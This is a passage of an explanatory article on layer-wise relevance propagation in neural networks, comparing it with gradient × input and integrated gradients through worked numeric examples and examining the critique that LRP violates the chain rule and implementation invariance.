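# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the chain rule

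## What is attribution, and what does the chain rule do in a network?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network by distributing that output backward, layer by layer, until every input has a score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected that LRP passes back ratios of finite differences instead of the derivatives used in ordinary backpropagation. They argued that the chain rule fails for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises the same objection to LRP in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

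To judge the objection, we need to know what the chain rule guarantees in a network and what an input's score is supposed to mean.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units. Every unit puts out one number, its activation. To get it, unit k multiplies each activation aⱼ in the previous layer by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products, and adds a constant bₖ, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation:

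zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

A fixed nonlinear function then turns zₖ into the activation. The usual example is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function.

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

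h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the two pre-activations are 3 and 2. Both hidden units are on, and the output is 3·3 − 2·2 = 5.

### The chain rule and backpropagation

The partial derivative ∂y/∂x₁ is the change in y divided by the change in x₁, while x₂ stays fixed, in the limit where the change in x₁ shrinks to nothing. The chain rule gives the derivative of a composed function. If y depends on h, and h depends on x, then

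dy/dx = dy/dh · dh/dx

When x reaches y through several intermediate units, each route adds its own product:

∂y/∂x = Σⱼ ∂y/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂x

Backpropagation applies this from the output backward. In the small network, the derivatives of y with respect to h₁ and h₂ are the last layer's weights, 3 and −2. The next step back crosses the ReLUs. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so here both factors are 1. Last come the first layer's weights:

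∂y/∂x₁ = 3·1·2 + (−2)·1·1 = 4

∂y/∂x₂ = 3·1·1 + (−2)·1·(−1) = 5

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative of an output with respect to an input as a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinearities. Computing this sum path by path is impractical, because a network with ten fully connected hidden layers of 100 units has 10²⁰ paths from each input to each output. Backpropagation instead computes one derivative per unit, stores it, and reuses it for the layers closer to the input.

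Most people know the procedure from training, where it computes the derivative of the error with respect to the weights. *Propagation-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) describes its use for explanation, where the weights are fixed and it computes the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input.

For the dispute over LRP, the important fact is that these derivatives do not depend on the hidden units at all. Near the input (1, 2) both ReLUs are on and can be dropped from the formulas, which leaves

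y = 3(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂ + 3) = 4x₁ + 5x₂ − 9

The 4 and the 5 appear directly, and h₁ and h₂ are gone. We can also rebuild the network without changing its output for any input, by doubling everything inside the first hidden unit, so that it becomes ReLU(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5. The path from x₁ through that unit contributed 3·1·2 = 6 before the change and contributes 1.5·1·4 = 6 after it. The chain rule must give the same overall derivative however we divide a function into intermediate steps, because that derivative depends only on the relationship between inputs and outputs.

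One small exception is at zero, where ReLU has a kink and therefore no derivative. Software has to pick a value there, typically 0. The functions x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) are equal, but at x = 0 software that picks 0 returns a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. This affects isolated points and boundaries, and the argument about LRP does not depend on it.

### Attribution and the baseline

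An input's derivative and its contribution to the output are different things, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues take a linear forecast of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars of the 115,000-dollar forecast, and the second contributes 10,000.

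In LRP, an attribution assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a measurement) a score for how much it contributed to one output of the model. The score is negative when the feature lowered the output.

The 105,000 dollars is what the first investment contributed compared with investing nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues include this kind of comparison in their definition of an attribution, which explains the output at an input x relative to a baseline input x′. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. The baseline they use is a black image for image networks and, for text, zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words.

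They also advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attribution scores can be read as shares of the output. That is not always possible. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures, and it still returned boxes and class scores. In such a case, the attribution scores can only account for the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

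Zero is not always the natural baseline. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper on DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they use all zeros, which is the background. For DNA sequences, they use the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Some methods have a built-in baseline instead of one the user chooses, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) puts LRP in this class.

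### Gradient × input, and where it fails

In the investment example, multiplying each derivative by its input gave the right contributions. Gradient × input carries the recipe over to networks:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

where F is the function that the network computes and the derivative is taken at the input itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Geometrically, one follows the tangent at x back to the origin, so the implicit baseline is all zeros.

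A tangent matches a function only while the function stays straight. In the small network, the scores are 1·4 = 4 and 2·5 = 10, for a total of 14. The output at the zero input is −6, because h₁ is off there and h₂ is 3, so the output changed by only 5 − (−6) = 11. The tangent overshoots because it treats h₁ as on all the way back to zero, when h₁ switches off before then.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case with a single input:

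f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function equals 1 − 1 = 0 at the baseline x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and is flat from there on, so it equals 1 at the input x = 2. The change in the input therefore accounts for the entire change in the output. But the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input gives 2·0 = 0 and assigns no credit to the model's only feature.

This problem is called saturation, and it is a concern in practice as well as in theory. Shrikumar and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that the gates in recurrent networks, which control what the network keeps in memory, have nearly flat responses at high and low inputs, where they may matter most. Their later paper describes a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays level. When both inputs are 1, the derivatives are zero. Removing either input alone doesn't change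 the output, because the other keeps the sum at 1. Both tests therefore make the inputs look irrelevant, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero.

### Sensitivity and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues define a requirement, called sensitivity, that rules out this failure. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradient × input violates sensitivity for f.

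Completeness asks for more. The scores must add up to the change in the output:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

In work on LRP, the property corresponding to completeness is called conservation. It gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums.

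Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Strictly, the implication also requires that features that did not change get zero attribution. Otherwise a method could assign the whole change in output to an unchanged feature, and the sum would still be correct. Completeness alone fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the features. The gap is harmless for methods that multiply each score by the change in its feature, because they give unchanged features zero.

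Gradient × input is complete for ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way, the products xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ add up to exactly the output. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict when they limit completeness to linear functions. In the small network above, the biases prevent the products from adding up to the output.

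### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that passes the test of sensitivity and still uses nothing except true derivatives. Their proposal, integrated gradients, walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

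Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is 2α. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The change in x is 2, so the score is 2·½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The same method applies to the small network with the zero baseline. At the point (α, 2α), the pre-activation of h₁ is 4α − 1, so h₁ is off for the first quarter of the line and on for the rest. The other unit is on throughout. The derivative with respect to x₁ is −2 for the first quarter and 4 for the rest, an average of 2.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 and then 5, an average of 4.25. Multiplying these averages by the inputs gives scores of 1·2.5 = 2.5 and 2·4.25 = 8.5. The scores add up to 11, which is the true change in the output, whereas gradient × input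 gave 14.

That they add up is a consequence of the chain rule. Write g(α) for the output at the point α along the line. Each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The derivation doesn't involve hidden units, so two networks that compute the same function get the same integrated gradients.

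Integrated gradients still requires a choice of baseline, which can change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients splits the output evenly, ½ and ½. With (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ changed. Both results are valid, since they explain different comparisons. The baseline also has a large effect on real images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs. The benchmark score, where higher is better, was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour one and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

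The averaging also adds computing time. A program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and each point needs its own backward pass, whereas LRP needs only one in total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

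## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work?

LRP gets by with a single backward pass because it uses only the numbers that the network computed for the input in question.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which appeared in the journal PLOS ONE. Image classifiers could name what was in a photograph but didn't show which part of it had led to the answer. The researchers wanted to produce a heatmap, a copy of the image with each pixel coloured by its score, so that a human expert could check a decision and look more closely at the regions behind it. The paper covers neural networks and kernel classifiers, an older type that compares an image with stored training examples. Fraunhofer HHI, one of the Berlin institutes that developed the method,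 lists later extensions to recurrent networks and k-means clustering on its web page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

Bach and colleagues used classifiers that output a positive number if the object is present and a negative one if it is absent, so zero means complete uncertainty. They wanted to know what had moved the output away from zero. They didn't use the derivative, the obvious tool, because the slope at the input has no direct relation to the output's value there.

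They also considered a method that, unlike LRP, needs a second image. It expands the function around a nearby image where the output is exactly zero. The nearest such image can look identical to the original, and then the difference between the two explains nothing. Moving in a straight line towards an image of another class also leads to a point where the output is zero, but the image there probably doesn't look natural.

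### The backward pass

The program first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores every activation. Then we pick the output to explain. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues explain a classifier's decision by starting from the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. If the prediction is wrong, we can start from the correct class instead and look for the features that favoured it. The chosen score becomes the relevance of its output unit, and all other output units get zero.

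From there, each unit k sends a message Rⱼ←ₖ to every unit j that feeds it. Two equations govern the messages:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

According to the first equation, unit k hands on exactly the relevance it has. The second defines the relevance of unit j as the sum of what it receives from above. Together they make the total the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

where the last sum runs over the inputs. This is conservation in LRP. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The total that LRP conserves is the output itself. In the small network from the previous section that is 5, whereas integrated gradients with a zero baseline accounted for a change of 11.

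Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints and not by one formula, so many rules qualify, including some bad ones. Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias receives activations 2 and 1 through weights 3 and −1. The contributions are 6 and −1, the pre-activation is 5, and we let the unit's relevance be 5 as well. Splitting the relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 6 to 1, gives about 4.29 and 0.71. These shares add up to 5, so the split conserves relevance, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the pre-activation. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that conservation alone doesn't make a decomposition meaningful. They want negative scores to mark negative contributions.

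### LRP-0

The basic rule keeps the signs. Unit j supplied aⱼwⱼₖ to the pre-activation of unit k, so it gets that fraction of the relevance of unit k:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

For our unit, the fractions are 6/5 and −1/5, and the messages are 6 and −1.

Because the numerator in LRP-0 multiplies activation by weight, a feature that is missing (activation 0) or that the unit ignores (weight 0) receives no relevance. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts the rule with sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature by its squared or absolute weight. On our unit, sensitivity analysis would give scores of 9 and 1 with squared weights, or 3 and 1 with absolute weights, even for an image in which the first feature is missing.

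The formula contains no derivative, so the activation function need not be differentiable. Bach and colleagues tried this on a kernel classifier trained to detect polygons in small image tiles that could also contain circles. One step in the classifier's image coding uses ranks, which change in jumps. They used LRP for the layers below the kernel and judged the result by eye. The heatmap they show has positive scores around the polygons and weakly negative ones around the circles, although the classifier was not given the shapes' locations.

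### The other rules

LRP-0 divides by zₖ, and zₖ can be close to zero while the contributions are large. With contributions of 6 and −5.99, one unit of relevance would turn into 600 for one input and −599 for the other. LRP-ε, also from the 2015 paper, pushes the denominator away from zero:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

With ε = 1, our unit passes down 6/6 · 5 = 5 and −1/6 · 5 ≈ −0.83. These add up to about 4.17, so 0.83 of the unit's relevance is lost. In general, the stabiliser absorbs the fraction ε/(|zₖ| + ε), which is 1/6 at a pre-activation of 5 and 10/11 at 0.1. Samek, Arras and colleagues regard this loss as useful because it suppresses units whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which makes the heatmap sparser.

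The z+ rule ignores negative contributions altogether. Writing (·)⁺ for the positive part of a number,

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ · Rₖ

Our unit now passes all 5 to the first input and 0 to the second. If the output is positive and the network uses this rule throughout, no score can be negative. Ancona and colleagues excluded deep Taylor decomposition, the method associated with this rule, from their comparison because it assumes that the input holds no negative evidence, which they found false for their tasks.

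The αβ rule treats the positive and the negative contributions as two separate pools:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻] · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

where (·)⁻ is the negative part. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive pool receives 10 and the negative pool −5. Our unit has one input in each pool, so the messages are 10 and −5. The total is still 5, but the second input, which took only 1 off the pre-activation, now gets a score as large as the unit's whole relevance. Each pool's total depends on α and β alone, however large or small the contributions in it. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives back the z+ rule.

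The 2015 paper has a plus sign in front of β and the condition α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 in the later form is α = 2, β = −1 in the original notation. Bach and colleagues illustrate conservation with α = β = ½, which would give 2.5 to each input of our unit, including the one that lowered the pre-activation.

LRP-γ is a softer way to favour positive contributions. It comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and it enlarges the positive weights before sharing out:

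Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

With γ = 0.25, the weight 3 becomes 3.75 and the weight −1 stays the same. The contributions become 7.5 and −1, which add up to 6.5, so the messages are 7.5/6.5 · 5 ≈ 5.77 and −1/6.5 · 5 ≈ −0.77. The rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches z+ as γ grows without limit.

In practice, people mix the rules within one network. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output. For the convolutional layers below, which scan the image with small filters, they prefer rules that favour positive contributions, because they argue that it is hard to separate each pixel's positive or negative effect in a deep stack of such layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, likewise uses LRP-ε with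 ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. "LRP" can therefore refer to different computations in different papers, and a claim about one rule may not hold for another.

### What happens to the bias

Our unit had no bias, but most units do, and the bias also contributes to the pre-activation. LRP papers handle this contribution in one of two ways.

The 2015 paper defines zₖ with the bias included and divides by that. The messages then add up to

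Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

and the missing part, Rₖ · bₖ/zₖ, stays with the bias. Give our unit a bias of 1, so that its pre-activation is 6, and let its relevance be 6 too. LRP-0 still passes down 6 and −1, and the bias keeps 1. With a bias of −2, the pre-activation and the relevance are 3. The messages are once more 6 and −1, which is 2 more than the unit had, and the bias takes −2 to balance the account. So the bias can inject relevance as well as absorb it. Conservation is exact only if we count the biases as recipients.

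The alternative is to leave the bias out of the denominator and divide by the sum of the contributions, which is 5 here. With the bias of 1, the messages become 7.2 and −1.2, and with the bias of −2 they become 3.6 and −0.6. The messages now add up exactly to the unit's relevance, but the effect of the bias, a constant, is attributed to the inputs. Bach and colleagues also mention a compromise, which is to compute the bias's share first and then spread it over the inputs.

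This may look like bookkeeping, but it can reverse a score. Take the small network from the previous section again:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, we had h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and y = 5. The output unit receives a contribution of 9 from h₁ and −4 from h₂, so LRP-0 assigns them these values as their relevances.

With the biases in the denominator, h₁ has contributions 2 and 2 and pre-activation 3, so it passes 6 to each input and −3 to its bias. The other unit has contributions 1 and −2 and pre-activation 2, so it passes 1/2 · (−4) = −2 to x₁, −2/2 · (−4) = 4 to x₂, and −6 to its bias. The scores are 6 − 2 = 4 for x₁ and 6 + 4 = 10 for x₂. These sum to 14, and adding the biases' −9 brings the total back to 5.

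Without the biases, h₁ splits its relevance of 9 into 4.5 for each input. For h₂, the contributions 1 and −2 now add up to −1. Dividing by −1 flips the sign of both messages, to 4 for x₁ and −8 for x₂. The final scores are 8.5 and −3.5. They add up to 5, as conservation requires, but x₂ has gone from the larger positive score to a negative one. This happens because h₂ is on only because of its bias, so the sum without the bias has the wrong sign.

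### Where the derivative is replaced

Gradient × input gave the same scores, 4 and 10, for this network. Rearranging LRP-0 slightly shows why the scores match and where the rule differs from backpropagation in other networks.

Write the relevance of each unit as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. At the output the relevance is the activation, so the factor there is 1. Let φ be the nonlinearity, so that aₖ = φ(zₖ), and keep the bias in zₖ. LRP-0 becomes

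aⱼcⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · φ(zₖ)cₖ

The activation aⱼ appears on both sides and cancels:

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · φ(zₖ)/zₖ · cₖ

Now compare the recursion by which backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ. If we call that derivative δⱼ,

δⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · φ′(zₖ) · δₖ

The two lines have the same weights, the same sums and the same order of computation. They differ only at the nonlinearity, where LRP-0 uses φ(zₖ)/zₖ and backpropagation uses the slope φ′(zₖ). At the inputs, LRP multiplies the factor by the input, just as gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the input.

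If φ(0) = 0, the replacement is a difference ratio measured from zero:

φ(z)/z = (φ(z) − φ(0)) / (z − 0)

The ratio of a unit's output to its input z is the average slope of the activation function between 0 and z. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the derivative, so the scores match. For a curved function, the ratio and the derivative differ. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is steep at the origin and levels off towards 1. At z = 2 it equals about 0.96, so the ratio is about 0.48, while the derivative is about 0.07.

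In a network with one input and one unit, y = tanh(2x), LRP-0 and gradient × input give different scores at x = 1. LRP-0 multiplies the input and weight by the ratio of the unit's activation to its pre-activation, which gives 1 · 2 · 0.48 ≈ 0.96, the whole output. Gradient × input uses the derivative of tanh instead of this ratio and gives 1 · 2 · 0.07 ≈ 0.14, because the unit is close to saturation. The ratio measures both values from zero, so LRP has an implicit reference value of zero at every nonlinearity, even though the user doesn't choose a baseline. DeepLIFT instead uses the unit's activation at a baseline input that the user chooses.

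Ancona and colleagues proved the general result (their Proposition 1) that LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity f. The proof is by induction from the output downwards. At the output unit the relevance is the output itself, which the rule turns into the weight times f(z)/z times the activation. If the claim holds for one layer, substituting it into the LRP rule gives the same form for the layer below. The proof includes the bias in the denominator and assumes that ε is small enough to neglect, so strictly it is a theorem about LRP-0. For larger ε the factor becomes f(z)/(z + ε · sign(z)), which for a ReLU at ε = 1 and z = 5 is 0.83, whereas the derivative is 1.

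Software for training networks already computes derivatives automatically, so Ancona and colleagues need only a few lines of code to replace the slope at each nonlinearity with the ratio. The usual backward pass, followed by multiplication with the input, then produces LRP scores.

The rearrangement also shows that a small denominator can make a message explode only if the unit's relevance stays large while its pre-activation shrinks. For ReLU and tanh, the relevance φ(z)c shrinks with z. As Ancona and colleagues point out, the ratio φ(z)/z tends to the slope of φ at zero and stays bounded even without a stabiliser. That guarantee no longer holds if we leave the bias out of the denominator, because the contributions can then cancel even when the unit is strongly active.

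It also disappears if φ(0) is not zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, equals ½ at zero. Its ratio φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while its true slope at both points is about 0.25, so the ratio is no longer an average slope. Ancona and colleagues trained networks with different nonlinearities on handwritten digits. LRP-ε failed to give meaningful attributions for the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at zero, even though the networks had test accuracies above 98 per cent. They suspect that the huge ratios near zero concentrate the scores on a few features. Bach and colleagues had offered their formula for tanh and ReLU, both of which pass through the origin.

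The rules that favour positive contributions change more than the nonlinearity. For LRP-γ in a ReLU network, Samek, Montavon and colleagues derive

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · max(0, zₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ

where the sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. They describe this as a smooth variant of the chain rule, and also as a gradient biased towards positive values. On our unit with γ = 0.25, the true derivatives are the weights 3 and −1, and the LRP factors are about 2.88 and −0.77. The factors under z+ are 2.5 and 0. A ReLU therefore doesn't bring these rules back to the derivative, because the weights in the recursion are no longer the network's own.

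### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules were first justified by intuitions about fair shares, without a derivation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derived several of them. It returns to the Taylor expansion around a point where the output is zero, but applies it to one unit at a time, because such a point is hard to find for a whole network but takes only a line of algebra to find for a single ReLU unit.

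Suppose the relevance of unit k is its activation times a constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. Choose a reference point ã in the layer below, on the edge of the region where the unit is on, so that its activation there is zero. Within that region the unit is linear, and the expansion has no error term. Input j receives

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼ − ãⱼ) · wⱼₖ · cₖ

that is, the distance it moved from the reference point times its weight times the constant. Different reference points give different rules. For our unit, with activations (2, 1), weights (3, −1) and c = 1, they work out as follows.

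| Rule | Reference point | Pre-activation there | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 6 and −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.33, 0.17) | 0.83 | 5 and −0.83 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (0.08, 0.23) | 0 | 5.77 and −0.77 |
| z+ | (0.33, 1) | 0 | 5 and 0 |

The reference point for LRP-0 is the origin, where both activations are zero. The z+ rule lowers only the activation with the positive weight, until the unit's output reaches zero. The second input is unchanged, so it receives no relevance. At the reference point for LRP-ε, the output is still above zero, and the remaining 0.83 is exactly the relevance that the rule loses. The table omits the αβ rule with α = 2 because, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues, the αβ rule can be derived this way only when α = 1 and β = 0.

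The two treatments of the bias correspond to different reference points. The 2015 paper derives the basic rule from the nearest zero on the line segment between the origin and the actual activations. For our unit with bias −2, that point is (0.8, 0.4), and the messages are 3.6 and −0.6, as when we left the bias out. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) uses the origin as the reference point for the same rule, which gives 6 and −1, as when we kept the bias in the denominator. The two reference points coincide for a unit without a bias.

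Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that with this framework the rules no longer look like heuristics. The framework does give a reason to prefer one rule to another, since LRP-0 uses a reference point far from the data and a closer one should bring fewer irrelevant factors into the comparison. But the derivation is weaker than it looks. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that zero is not in general a valid reference point for LRP-0. With a bias of 1, for instance, our unit is still active when all its inputs are zero.

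Treating c as constant is a further assumption. Below the top layer, c stands for everything that happens in the higher layers, which depends on the activations. Samek, Arras and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that this dependence is diluted because it passes through two nested sums. Their argument makes it plausible that c varies slowly, but it does not bound the error.

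## What is the argument that LRP breaks the chain rule?

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues presented an objection based on the ratio φ(z)/z, which LRP-0 uses where backpropagation uses the slope. They call such ratios "discrete gradients", including those that DeepLIFT measures from a baseline input.

They see some merit in the ratios, because a large step can reach past a region where the function is flat. They conclude that LRP and DeepLIFT satisfy sensitivity, a requirement that gradient × input fails. In their own example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, this is true of DeepLIFT but not of LRP-0. The hidden unit's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½ and DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2 · ½ = 1. LRP-0 gives x a score of 0, because the hidden unit outputs 0 at x = 2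 and the whole output comes from the bias.

The objection from Sundararajan and colleagues concerns a second requirement. They turned to formal requirements, or axioms, because they didn't trust experiments to show which attribution method is right. A common test changes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. But the altered image may look unnatural, and the output may fall only because the network never saw anything like it in training. They couldn't think of an experiment that separates this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method.

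### The argument step by step

1. An attribution assigns the credit or blame for an output to the input features. This definition doesn't mention hidden units, so functionally equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input, should get identical attributions. This requirement is implementation invariance.
2. Derivatives satisfy it because of the chain rule. Let g be the input of a system, f its output and h some quantity in between. We can compute ∂f/∂g directly, or as ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g, and the result is the same, so the choice of h makes no difference.
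3. LRP and DeepLIFT keep the backward pass of backpropagation, but they multiply difference ratios where backpropagation multiplies derivatives.
4. The chain rule does not hold in general for difference ratios.
5. Therefore LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance.

For the claim that the chain rule fails, the paper prints this inequality:

(f(x₁) − f(x₀)) / (g(x₁) − g(x₀)) ≠ (f(x₁) − f(x₀)) / (h(x₁) − h(x₀)) · (h(x₁) − h(x₀)) / (g(x₁) − g(x₀))

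Here x₀ and x₁ are two points, such as the baseline and the actual input, not two features. The left side is the direct ratio from g to f, and the right side is the product of the ratios through h. The paper gives no proof or numerical example of the inequality. It needs at least a check, because the difference in h appears to cancel on the right, which would make the two sides equal.

Ancona and colleagues make the same claim, writing that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. In their experiments, DeepLIFT still approximated integrated gradients well in most cases, especially for simple models.

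Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, use the words "chain rule" for the same operation that the critics reject. They define a multiplier as a feature's contribution divided by the change in that feature. To get the multiplier across two layers, they multiply the multipliers for each layer and sum over the hidden units, and they call this the chain rule for multipliers. They prove that contributions computed this way add up to the change in the output. The proof concerns one network at a time, so it leaves open whether an equivalent network would produce the same multipliers. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Shrikumar and colleagues use "chain rule" for a way of composing ratios, while the critics use it for a guarantee that the result doesn't depend on the hidden units.

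### Why the critics care

If a method violates implementation invariance, its scores may depend on aspects of the network that don't affect its behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more adjustable parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two different settings can give the same function. Training may end at either one, depending on the random starting values. The two trained networks would then make the same predictions for every input but get different explanations, which the critics consider undesirable. Their evidence is a pair of networks that they constructed by hand, and they don't report a case in which training produced such a pair.

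### Two networks for one function

The appendix of the paper uses the letters f and g again, this time for two whole networks, and x₁ and x₂ are now the two input features:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks have one hidden ReLU for each input and an output ReLU applied to the first hidden activation minus the second. They have the same weights and differ only in where they add a bias of −1, which is at the output unit in f and at the first hidden unit in g.

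To prove that f and g are equivalent, we consider two cases. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the output units of f and g have the same pre-activation and output. If x₁ is less than 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, leaves it negative, so f is 0. In g, ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, and subtracting ReLU(x₂) gives 0 or less, so g is also 0.

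In the second case, the two output units have different pre-activations but the same outputs. At the baseline (0, 0), the pre-activation is −1 in f and 0 in g, and the final ReLU turns both into 0. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't tell the networks apart, but DeepLIFT also uses the pre-activations.

The input to explain is (3, 1), where f = ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1 and g = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The output has risen from 0 to 1, so a complete attribution must add up to 1.

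### Where the published scores come from

The paper prints the scores without the working, but each of them takes only a few lines to derive.

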